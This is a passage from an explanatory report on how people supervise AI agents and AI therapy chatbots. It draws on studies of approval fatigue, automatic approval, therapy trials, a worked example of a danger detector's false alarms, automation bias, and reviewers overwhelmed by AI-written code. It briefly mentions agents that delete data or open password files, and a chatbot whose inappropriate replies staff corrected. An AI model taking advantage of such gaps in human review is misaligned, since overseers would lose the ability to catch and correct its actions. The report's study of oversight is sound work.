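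Anthropic interprets these figures as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In a sample of interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and only 7% came from users who wanted to take the next step themselves.

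The increase in interruptions doesn't necessarily mean that experienced users supervise the agent more carefully. A user who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing approval. Once she turns on automatic approval, interrupting becomes the main way to stop it, so interruptions could rise even if she paid less attention. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also give the agent harder work that needs more correction.

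The users with 750 sessions aren't typical either. Anthropic tracked people who had signed up since September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February 2026 averaged about five a day. People who dislike letting an agent run may have quit long before that.

Control also depends on the agent stopping on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Of the stops Anthropic sampled, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches and 11% were to ask for approval or confirmation.

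Records of other companies' agents show less human involvement in harder tasks. Anthropic estimates that a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. An AI model made these estimates and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. Across all tasks, only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, seemed irreversible.

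Office work could develop differently from software development. Developers can test code before they release it and can usually restore an earlier version, but a payroll officer can't test a bank transfer in the same way. Checking an AI agent's payroll calculation may also take as much expertise as doing it. Evidence on office work is still limited, because software made up nearly half of the agent actions Anthropic examined on its public service and no other field exceeded a few per cent.

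### Careful about code, less careful about actions

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code can miss harm done by an agent's actions, since an agent might delete data or open a file of passwords and still write a good program.

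How much autonomy a developer gave an agent depended more on the developer than on the activity. Workers who did the same task also disagreed in WORKBank, though they were asked what they wanted, while the developers were asked what they did. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review.

The sample isn't representative. Wu and colleagues recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the survey platform Prolific, and discarded nearly two-thirds of the submissions, most of them because people had answered suspiciously fast. They also had to simplify their main question because participants in a trial found the five roles from Feng and colleagues' scale slow and difficult to interpret. The final survey used a scale from close supervision to independent work. If people who use agents have trouble with these distinctions, answers from the general public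 warrant even more caution.

### Earned trust or fatigue?

Users who approve fewer actions because they have learned that an agent is reliable are choosing to use less control, but users who have stopped reading approval requests may want as much control as before and not be getting it.

Some of Anthropic's evidence supports the first explanation. Automatic approval increases gradually with experience, as it would if people were learning what the agent does well. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But these users work for the company that makes the agent, and the company used Claude to judge whether each task had succeeded.

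The evidence that people tire of permission requests comes from asking them why they click. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away, and only three said they read them carefully. The sample is very small, but the complaint is easy to believe. Anthropic later reported that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who turn off all requests because they would otherwise face hundreds in a session.

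The same paper examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval request contained too little information. Approving a short, routine-looking command can authorise whatever code is hidden in the file it opens, so even a user who reads every word of the request may not know what she is allowing. The reports can't show how often automatic approval works well, because people seldom report an agent that worked properly.

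Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than other developers. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people relax only because they have seen nothing go wrong. It doesn't prove that fatigue is the cause, though, since the heaviest users may both hear about more incidents and face more approval requests.

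Trust and fatigue can also work together, because requests are most tedious when the answer is nearly always yes. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day, one in 500 is harmful, and each takes 15 seconds to check. The user would spend 25 minutes a day checking, or about two hours for each harmful action she could catch. That might be too long if she can undo the damage in a minute, but worthwhile if the action is a payment to sixty employees. A sensible user could therefore leave most requests unchecked even if she didn't fully trust the agent and wasn't worn out.

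The number of approvals can also fall for technical reasons. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code made 84% fewer permission requests when it could act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits the damage it can do. A sandbox user would approve far fewer actions even if her attitude to the agent hadn't changed.

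Fatigue probably explains many of the approvals that workers give without reading, while trust better explains why experienced users let an agent run and then step in. Approval rates alone can't distinguish fatigue from trust, and they are poor evidence that workers want less control. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, also advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. The practitioners said they adjusted their scrutiny to the risk of an action, their trust in the agent and the time they had, so someone who approves everything when busy may want more control at other times.

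Many "Always Allow" clicks may come from people who would have preferred to give a narrower permission. In *Options, Not Clicks*, participants used a system that let them permit a limited range of actions, which the agent could then take without asking again. They gave limited permissions 46.3% of the time, compared with 13.3% under the ordinary system. The new system allowed 41.9% of the agent's actions without a further request. Fourteen of the 16 participants said they would let an AI model decide when to ask them, but only if the stakes were low.

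Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said agents reduced their workload but were mentally demanding to supervise. When the researchers asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were about firm limits, visible actions or reversible results. In the payroll office, this could mean a maximum payment that the agent can't exceed, a clear list of what it has prepared, and a few hours in which the officer can cancel the transfer. She would then approve fewer individual steps.

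## Why do people want a human to have the final say?

People may want a human to have the final say because they doubt the AI's competence, want somebody to answer for mistakes, want a person who understands them, or want to make up their own minds. Doubt about competence is the reason most likely to fade as AI improves. Experiments can partly separate these reasons by changing one thing at a time, but the most useful experiments come from finance and general medicine, so applying them to therapy or AI coworkers takes some guesswork.

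### Doubt about the AI's competence

If people want a human in charge only because they think humans do the job better, they should switch to AI once it performs better. In an investment experiment from *Beyond algorithm aversion*, people generally preferred whichever promised the higher return. The researchers asked 211 British adults to imagine investing a tenth of their monthly income and to choose between a human expert and an algorithm, on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The average answer was 6.20 when the algorithm promised a 21% return and the expert 3%, and 1.78 when the expert promised 21% and the algorithm 3%. When both promised the same return, people leaned only slightly towards the expert.

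Patients awaiting surgery were less willing to choose the better performer. Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, studied 36 people due to have a hip replaced at a Berlin hospital. During the consultation in which patients agree to the operation, the researchers repeatedly asked them to choose between a doctor with poorer information and an AI with much better information but no doctor. On average, all three groups preferred the doctor. The preference was only slight to moderate, and it didn't change during the consultation. (A figure caption in the paper swaps the labels of the two options, but the abstract and discussion agree that patients preferred the doctor.)

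The sample is very small, with twelve patients in each group, and the researchers assigned patients to groups in order of arrival instead of randomly. In one group, a doctor answered the patients' questions. In the other two, the doctor typed the questions into ChatGPT and read out its replies, correcting any mistakes at the end. ChatGPT made errors in 38% of its answers when it worked alone and in 10% when it could consult the hospital's guidance. The patients who heard the more accurate version had the weakest preference for a doctor, but their preference was already the weakest before they heard any answers, so we can't attribute it to the better answers.

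The AI option also removed the doctor entirely, so the choice doesn't show what patients valued about having one. They may have wanted someone to notice their confusion or take responsibility, or they may not have believed the AI was more accurate. And the choice was about who should inform them, which matters less than who should decide.

People may doubt an AI's competence for longer than its performance justifies. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes experiments in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it was more accurate than human judgement. They may have expected the algorithm to be nearly perfect, or doubted that it could learn from its mistakes.

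A payroll officer can check an AI coworker's figures against timesheets, so she can base her trust on how accurate it has been. A patient has no similar way to check an AI therapist, because a reply can be comforting and still be bad advice. The patient could therefore keep doubting the AI after it becomes good at therapy, or stop doubting it before then.

### The comfort of a human's involvement

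*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a human's involvement changes how people respond to AI advice. Customers of a large European savings bank received investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a banker together. The banker had the final say over the advice, but the customers still decided what to do with their money.

In *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me*, customers followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved, especially for riskier investments, and in this setting they ended up financially better off. The banker seems to have worked largely as a "peripheral cue", something that persuades people without their weighing the content of the advice, by making the advice more emotionally appealing. Further analyses and an online experiment suggest that customers' expectations of better advice from a banker and an AI together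 don't explain the effect. A press release from HEC Paris, the business school where two of the researchers work, attributes the effect to "greater decision comfort".

People might still have this reason even if AI improves a lot, because it doesn't seem to depend on them thinking that the human improves the advice. But a human who does very little may be enough to satisfy them. A bank customer can't easily tell whether the banker studied the advice or just approved it. A therapy app might also reassure its users by naming a supervising clinician who rarely looks at anything, although the experiment tested only financial advice.

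A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, also found that people generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but showed no significant preference when they were only evaluating what a human or an AI had produced. According to the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, the preference for human advice was weaker when the decision felt distant, for example because it had little personal relevance. This suggests that human involvement would matter more to a therapy patient than to an officer correcting other people's pay, though it might matter a great deal to an employee whose own promotion is at stake.

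### Someone to answer for the decision

People may find a human's involvement comforting partly because they know somebody is responsible. To test this, an experiment would have to keep the AI's advice and the human's involvement the same and change only whether the human has to answer for the result. The savings bank experiment compared advice with and without a banker, so we can't tell from it how much responsibility mattered.

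Workers may want the final say because they will have to answer for what the AI does, like the loan officers who had to explain software's decisions to customers.

*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) proposes that workers override algorithms to look skilled. It supports this with a mathematical model, not an experiment. In the model, a worker has some information of her own and sees an algorithm's recommendation, while others judge her skill by what she does. If only highly skilled workers overrode the algorithm, doing so would prove that a worker was highly skilled, so less skilled workers would have a reason to override it too. In the resulting equilibrium, where nobody gains by behaving differently, workers sometimes override the algorithm even when its information is better than theirs.

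The paper connects this model to a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. This fits the theory, but the same result could occur if judges honestly overestimated their own judgement.

In the model, workers override an algorithm more when it is more uncertain, so better AI should reduce this motive. But a worker also needs to show that she contributes something. According to the paper, someone who never overrides an algorithm may find it hard to justify keeping her job, and this worry could grow as the algorithm improves.

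The wish for someone *else* to be answerable should weaken less as AI improves and makes fewer mistakes. A patient harmed by a mistake will still want a person who can explain it and put it right, particularly if an AI can't be morally responsible. In therapy, this reason favours professional oversight. At work, it often favours giving the final say to the person using the AI, since she may have to answer for its mistakes.

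### Being understood by a person

People may also want a human to decide because they think only a human will appreciate their circumstances. *Beyond algorithm aversion* cites research by Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, who found that patients rejected medical AI partly because they feared it would neglect what was unique about them.

But people can feel cared for by a message that an AI wrote. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 members of a patient panel at Duke University Health System in late 2023 for *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*. The survey covered general medicine, not therapy. Participants read replies to three imagined patients, who had asked about a repeat prescription, a drug's side effects and a scan that might show cancer. Doctors wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5, an early model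 behind ChatGPT, wrote the others. Doctors checked the AI's replies for accuracy and changed very little.

The researchers also varied whether replies were labeled as written by a human, labeled as written by AI, or left unlabeled, and some of the labels were false. This separates the effect of the words from the effect of believing that a person wrote them.

| Comparison | Difference on a 5-point scale |
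|---|---|
| AI's words or doctors' words: satisfaction | AI 0.30 higher |
| AI's words or doctors' words: usefulness | AI 0.28 higher |
| AI's words or doctors' words: feeling cared for | AI 0.43 higher |
| AI label or human label: satisfaction | AI label 0.13 lower |
| AI label or no label: satisfaction | AI label 0.09 lower |

The AI's largest lead was on feeling cared for, where we might have expected doctors to do better. Its replies tended to be longer and more detailed, and Cavalier and colleagues think they probably seemed more empathetic. But a busy doctor's short reply is fairly easy to beat, and a therapist has much more time to show she understands.

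Telling people that an AI wrote the reply reduced their satisfaction by 0.13 points, less than the 0.30 points that the AI's words had added. The two effects didn't significantly depend on each other, so we can roughly add them. An AI's reply labeled as AI would score about 0.17 points higher for satisfaction than a doctor's reply labeled as human. The label's effect didn't vary significantly with the seriousness of the message, even when the patient might have had cancer.

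The researchers asked people which of five disclosures they liked best. The most popular was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools", which a third of those who answered ranked first. Many people apparently like a doctor's name on a message even when software helped to write it, much as people liked having the banker involved.

These findings don't show that patients would let an AI decide about their treatment. Participants were rating replies to imagined patients, and people in the meta-analysis were more open to AI when they didn't have to act. A person can also feel cared for by one message without feeling that its author understands them. Therapy may depend on whether the therapist remembers what a patient said months earlier and sees why it matters now.

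People's wish to be understood by a human depends partly on what an AI writes. That part should weaken as AI improves, and a model from 2023 had already weakened it for short medical messages. The part that depends on a person being there may last, because labeling a message as AI-written lowered satisfaction whoever had written it. Being understood probably matters more in therapy than in most tasks shared with an AI coworker, such as correcting payroll. At work, it matters more when an employer is judging someone, for instance when deciding whether her family circumstances excuse several late arrivals.

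### Deciding for oneself

Even a little control can make people more willing to use an algorithm. In a 2018 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, people were more likely to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different task and 280 participants in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025).

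Participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour and earned a bigger bonus for more accurate predictions. They knew that an algorithm's predictions were wrong by 80 bicycles on average. One group had to choose between using all 20 of the algorithm's predictions unchanged and making their own, and 51.1% chose the algorithm. A second group had the same choice but could change each of the algorithm's predictions by up to 50 bicycles, and 73.9% chose the algorithm. Fifty bicycles was about a quarter of the average number of rentals, 190, so people could change the predictions noticeably but couldn't simply replace them with their own.

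Bohlen and colleagues also showed some participants how the algorithm used information such as the temperature and time of day. Of these, 63.9% chose the algorithm, compared with 60.2% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Being able to change the result seems to have mattered more than understanding it, although the sample was too small to detect a modest effect of understanding.

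People who could adjust the algorithm's predictions also made smaller errors, averaging 109.5 bicycles compared with 128.3 for people who couldn't. This is probably mainly because more of them used the algorithm, which usually did better than people working alone. But the experiment doesn't completely separate a wish for control from doubt about the algorithm's competence. Some participants may have wanted to adjust the predictions because they expected to improve them, and 67 of the 68 people who beat the algorithm had access to its predictions.

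*Beyond algorithm aversion* separates the two motives better by varying control and results independently. Participants compared a human expert with an algorithm. The expert and the algorithm each offered either a good or a worse result, and either left the final say to the participant or acted automatically. The abstract gives a total of 841 participants, but the three samples in the paper add up to 631.

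The first experiment used the imagined investment. In the second, 210 people received a real £1 to invest. In the third, another 210 imagined that a human or an algorithm would choose a romantic date for them, with a match that was either 95% or 75% accurate. The researchers measured the importance of each factor with η² (eta squared), the share of all the variation in people's answers that the factor explains:

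η² = variation explained by the factor ÷ total variation

| Experiment | Final say over the algorithm | Final say over the human | Better result from the algorithm | Better result from the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 1.4% | 2.0% | 25.5% | 20.1% |
| Investment with real money | 0.5% | 0.0% | 24.8% | 21.4% |
| Imagined date | 14.8% | 13.3% | 10.1% | 7.5% |

Having the final say hardly mattered for the imagined investment, and it had no statistically significant effect when a real £1 was at stake. But people with the final say over the £1 could only approve the investment or take the money back, and they had little reason to refuse a predicted profit. People might care more about having the final say over their life savings.

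For dating, having the final say mattered more than accuracy. Part of the contrast with investment could come from the options offered, because a 21% return is seven times a 3% return, while 95% accuracy is only moderately better than 75%. But having the final say over the algorithm also had a larger effect for dating, moving the average answer by 1.70 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 0.50 for the imagined investment.

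People wanted the final say almost as much when the matchmaker was a human as when it was an algorithm. When the algorithm left the decision to them and the human didn't, they preferred the algorithm (average answer 5.55). The wish to decide for oneself therefore supports user control, but not necessarily professional oversight. A patient who has this wish may object as much to a clinician who contacts her family against her wishes as to an app that does so.

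More capable AI may not much weaken people's wish for the final say in personal matters, because people can want to choose their own partner even if someone else would choose well. Therapy seems closer to dating than to investing, since it concerns a person's own life and has no single measure of success. Correcting pay is more like investing, because there is usually a right answer. A payroll officer may give up the final say more readily once she trusts the figures, while an art director might want to keep it however good the AI becomes. Nobody in these experiments was a patient or worked with an AI agent, so these comparisons are plausible guesses.

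### An AI with goals of its own

People may also want a human in charge because an AI that acts independently seems threatening. Stories about AI often combine independence with feelings, so Pauketat, Shank and colleagues tried to separate them in four experiments with 2,702 Americans, reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2026). Participants read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant. Some descriptions made it autonomous, able to switch itself on and change its own goals. Others made it sentient, able to sense and feel things such as pleasure in a cool breeze.

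Autonomy increased the belief that AI is harmful in all three experiments that varied it, while sentience did so in only one of the three that varied sentience. That experiment varied sentience alone, and participants also rated the sentient assistant as much more autonomous, so they may have been reacting partly to the autonomy they assumed it had. When experiments described both qualities explicitly, only autonomy increased perceived harm.

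These effects were small. Autonomy raised perceived harm by about half a point on a seven-point scale in the first experiment. In the two largest experiments, it explained 1% or less of the variation. It also didn't increase support for banning advanced AI. Pauketat and colleagues didn't ask who should have the final say, so their results offer only a possible reason for wanting human control.

Unlike doubt about competence, this reason could become stronger as AI improves, if companies respond to better performance by letting AI systems act more independently. It seems to apply most directly to AI coworkers, since an AI mental health provider that only talks has fewer ways to act. But if an app claims to have feelings, its users may also suspect that it has its own goals.

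## Does human oversight deliver what people expect of it?

People who want a human in charge expect that person to prevent harm, improve results and answer for mistakes. Demand for oversight is stronger than the evidence that it does these things. In some trials, patients do slightly better when a human supports them through a digital treatment, but researchers don't yet seem to have tested whether having a human check an AI therapist's messages protects patients. At work, AI output can grow much faster than the number of people available to review it. A reviewer who approves work she had no time to read may then be blamed for mistakes she had little control over.

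### Trials of AI therapy with humans involved

*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (*NEJM AI*, 2025), reports a trial of the chatbot Therabot. Researchers randomly assigned 210 American adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waiting list. In all three groups, symptoms fell significantly more with Therabot than on the waiting list, after both four and eight weeks.

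In a trial of a therapy chatbot, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. About 100 people used the chatbot and sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff acted roughly once for every 900 messages. MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety* reports that Nicholas Jacobson monitored all the messages himself. The app also had an automatic prompt to call 911 or a crisis line, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

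We can't know how many of those 28 actions prevented harm, because everyone who used Therabot had somebody watching. The trial shows that people using a monitored chatbot did better than people on a waiting list. It also shows that the chatbot made mistakes its developers thought they had to correct, which is a decent reason for caution about running it unmonitored.

*Combining Artificial Intelligence and Human Support in Mental Health* (Palmer, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) reports a British study of an anxiety programme from the therapy company ieso. The researchers gave 299 adults an app that held typed conversations, mostly using text clinicians had written beforehand. A clinician assessed each person at the start. Research coordinators then phoned everyone every fortnight, reminded people who fell behind, and passed any sign of risk to a clinician. Participants could also ask to see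 a clinician at any time.

Anxiety scores started at about 12.5 on a scale from 0 to 21. They fell by an average of 5.4 points among everyone who enrolled, and by 7.4 among the 169 people the researchers counted as having followed the programme properly. Palmer and colleagues compared these results with the records of similar National Health Service patients. The app's users improved more than those waiting for treatment, and about as much as those who had face-to-face therapy. Clinicians spent an average of 1.6 hours in sessions with each participant, and coordinators spent additional time on phone calls.

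The company ran the study itself and didn't randomly assign anyone, and people who volunteer for an app study may differ from ordinary patients in ways that matching can't remove. We also can't tell how much of the improvement came from the humans. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that such chatbots reduced depression but had no significant effect on anxiety. Its programmes, patients and comparison groups differed from those in ieso's study, so we can't conclude that ieso's phone calls explain the different results.

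### A psychologist who changed nothing

A Swedish trial came closest to testing oversight in which a professional approves each message before the patient sees it. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, randomly assigned 263 adults with social anxiety to six groups. Five groups took the same nine-week online course. Four of these got written feedback on their exercises about once a week, from either a therapist or an AI, and the researchers told half of the people in these four groups the truth about its source and misled the other half. The fifth group got no feedback, and the sixth stayed on a waiting list.

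Before treatment, 74% of applicants rated the course as more credible with human feedback, and 14% with AI feedback. But on a social anxiety scale from 0 to 68, people with AI feedback finished an estimated 1.15 points worse than people with human feedback, a gap that chance could easily explain. What the researchers told people about the source of their feedback also made no detectable difference.

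More surprisingly, people who got feedback did no better than people who worked alone without it. They averaged 26.2 at the end, compared with 24.4 for the group working alone and 40.0 for the group that waited. This evidence is weak because the researchers stopped early, with 263 participants instead of the planned 480, and only 20 of the 44 people working alone gave final scores. Feedback could have had a modest benefit that the trial was too small to detect. The AI could also have been worse than the therapists by more than the 3.32 points the researchers had decided to tolerate.

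A licensed psychologist read every AI message and changed none of them. Perhaps none needed changing, or the psychologist might have missed something. The researchers could have checked by mixing in some deliberately bad messages. Even if every message was fine, the AI sent at most about 800 of them, to 88 people over nine weeks, so a fault that occurs once in a thousand messages could easily not have appeared.

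| Study | What the humans did | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Heinz and colleagues | Monitored messages, stepped in over safety, corrected replies | Monitored chatbot with a waiting list |
| Palmer and colleagues | Assessed patients, phoned them, followed up signs of risk | Supported app with records of similar patients |
| Hlynsson and colleagues | Approved each AI message | AI feedback with human feedback, no feedback and a waiting list |

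None of these studies randomised the oversight itself. The Swedish trial came close, but the psychologist read the messages in every AI group, so no patient got unchecked AI feedback. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which neither chatbot was supervised. The trial assigned 185 adults to an automated therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone, so it can show which chatbot helps more, but not what a supervisor would add to either.

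A trial to test whether oversight makes AI therapy safer would have to be very large, because serious harm is rare. Researchers also tend to exclude the people most likely to suffer it. Hlynsson and colleagues excluded anyone at significant risk of suicide, for good ethical reasons, but people most want a human involved when treating these patients.

### What a human guide adds

There is a larger body of research on whether online treatment works better with a human guide, who typically sends messages, answers questions and encourages the patient to continue. These trials test human support rather than oversight, because the guide isn't checking an AI's work. They are still relevant to the expectation that human involvement improves results.

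On average, a guide seems to help a little. *Self‐Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that guided self-help beat unguided self-help by 0.26 standard deviations across ten trials, a small effect. For depression, *Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects in Internet- and Mobile-Based Interventions for Depression* (2024) found a difference of 0.07, which wasn't statistically significant, but guidance mattered more for people whose depression was more severe at the start. *The Contribution of “Individual Participant Data” Meta-Analyses of Psychotherapies for Depression* describes an analysis of individual patients' data that found no significant difference between guided and unguided treatment for mild depression. This roughly fits the surveys, in which people want a clinician more as the stakes rise.

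Guides may do more to keep people in treatment, although the evidence is mixed. In one trial of a depression programme, 12.6% of people with a guide had dropped out by the end of treatment, compared with 22.7% of people without one (*Working alliance and its link to guidance in an internet-based intervention*). The difference had disappeared by the later follow-up. In the eating disorder trials, a guide made no significant difference to dropout. In *Web-Based, Human-Guided, or Computer-Guided Transdiagnostic Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in University Students* (2024), students with a human guide completed more sessions than those with automated guidance, but their symptoms didn't improve significantly more.

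The guide may not need to be a clinician. *The Effects of Nonclinician Guidance on Effectiveness and Process Outcomes*, a 2022 meta-analysis, found that guidance from people who weren't clinicians improved results compared with no guidance. In *Internet Treatment for Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (2010), Robinson, Titov and colleagues randomly assigned 150 adults to support from a clinician, support from a technician or delayed treatment, and the two supported groups improved by similar amounts. So part of the benefit of human involvement could come from company and encouragement, which cost less than clinical judgement. But being encouraging doesn't qualify someone to judge from a message whether a patient is about to hurt herself.

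### Looking for danger in 100,000 conversations

Jacobson read every Therabot conversation, but nobody could do that for a popular chatbot. Companies instead use software to pick out the conversations a person should see, as with ChatGPT's trusted contact feature. How well this works depends heavily on how rare real danger is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an app has 100,000 conversations a week and that 200 of them involve real danger. A detector catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 2% of the others. That sounds accurate. It gives 180 true alarms and 1,996 false ones, because 2% of 99,800 is a much bigger number than 90% of 200. Only about 8% of the flags are real:

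share of flags that are real = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of conversations that are dangerous (0.002), s is the share of dangerous ones that the detector catches (0.9), and f is the share of harmless ones that it flags (0.02). If each flag takes ten minutes to review, staff need about 363 hours a week, the work of about nine full-time employees.

The company can make the detector stricter or looser. All three rows of this table are invented, and the first is the case above.

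| Dangerous caught | Harmless flagged | True alarms | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are real | Staff hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 180 | 20 | 1,996 | 8% | 363 |
| 70% | 0.5% | 140 | 60 | 499 | 22% | 107 |
| 98% | 6% | 196 | 4 | 5,988 | 3% | 1,031 |

In the first case, the reviewers can't help the 20 people whom the detector missed, because they never see those conversations. They mainly separate the 180 correct flags from the 1,996 false alarms. That matters a lot if the police would otherwise be sent to 2,176 homes, and much less if the app would only show each person a crisis line, which it could do without a reviewer.

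Review also reduces the privacy of the people it is meant to protect. Each week, staff would read nearly 2,000 private conversations in which nobody was in danger. Someone who wants a human to have the final say in an emergency may not realise how many people would lose some privacy as a result.

Oversight is likely to fail if there are too few staff. If the company pays for 120 hours a week instead of the 363 needed, its staff can review a third of the flags properly and will reach about 60 of the 180 people in danger, unless they can tell which flags to open first. They could instead spend about three minutes on each flag. With eleven false alarms for every real one, a tired reviewer may well start to assume the next one is false too.

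The psychologist Robert Levenson, writing in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume, notes that humans tire and find it hard to sustain attention. He also warns against ignoring base rates when judging AI. Some people will come to harm after a chatbot fails to notice the danger, as some do while seeing a therapist, and he wants researchers to compare the two rates. Until they can, a terrible case in which an AI failed doesn't show that a human would have done better.

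### Agreeing with the machine

A reviewer with enough time may still accept a suggestion simply because it came from an AI. This tendency, called automation bias, is easiest to measure where researchers know the right answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

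Automation bias would be harder to detect in therapy, which seldom has a single right answer. The psychiatrist Daniel Barron, also in the American Academy volume, repeats a warning that clinicians may trust an AI's recommendations too much. He adds that some already follow professional guidelines just as blindly. A clinician working without AI therefore doesn't always think each case through afresh.

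Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). Humans working with AI generally did better than humans working alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mostly in decision-making tasks, and the results looked better for tasks that involved creating something.

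Two experiments suggest why human oversight improves on the AI's accuracy in some tasks but not others. In one, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. In the other, people told fake hotel reviews from real ones with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with only 69%. Knowing when to overrule the AI seems to depend on being good at the task, and people who aren't sometimes overrule it when it is right.

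These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's AI systems existed. If the pattern holds, better AI will make a human with the final say less likely to improve the average decision, because humans will outperform AI on fewer tasks. Hank Greely likewise can't rule out that AI therapy might sometimes work better without humans interfering.

Human oversight can be worthwhile even when it lowers average accuracy, because its purpose is sometimes to prevent rare, serious errors. For example, a payroll officer might wrongly hold back three good payments a month, which annoys three people for a day, but once a year stop the AI coworker from paying a whole department twice. Her review would be worth keeping even if her decisions were less accurate than the AI's overall. Experiments made up of ordinary cases can't show whether real overseers catch such errors.

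### Reviewers who fell behind

The best evidence on oversight at work comes from a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and examined 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting.

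After ten months, output per active developer had roughly doubled, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
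| Human approval with no comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated review by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved twice as many as before. Reviewers may have read the code they silently approved, since a simple change may need no comment. But the typical change had grown from 35 lines to 61, so we might have expected more comments.

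This looks more like a shortage of time than special trust in AI. He and colleagues found that, after accounting for size, AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month. The AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to acceptance, but there were too many for people to review them all.

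The measurable quality of the code didn't fall. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. Perhaps human review hadn't been catching many faults, or the AI reviewers caught the same ones. Any damage may also be slow to appear, because these measures miss hidden defects and code that nobody understands well enough to maintain. He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality. They studied one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools, so its reviewers may have had more code to review than most.

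The decline is less uniform in public software projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations. It found that, among changes with no trace of AI, about 80% were reviewed by someone other than the author. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap vanished when the results were weighted by contributor. For a group the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%, though it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use. A few prolific people may therefore account for much of the unreviewed work.

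*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source projects closed most changes made by a human and an AI together without any explicit review. People with little ownership of the code got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, which is the opposite of what sensible reviewers would do.

### Blame without control

Many people want a human involved so that somebody is answerable. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

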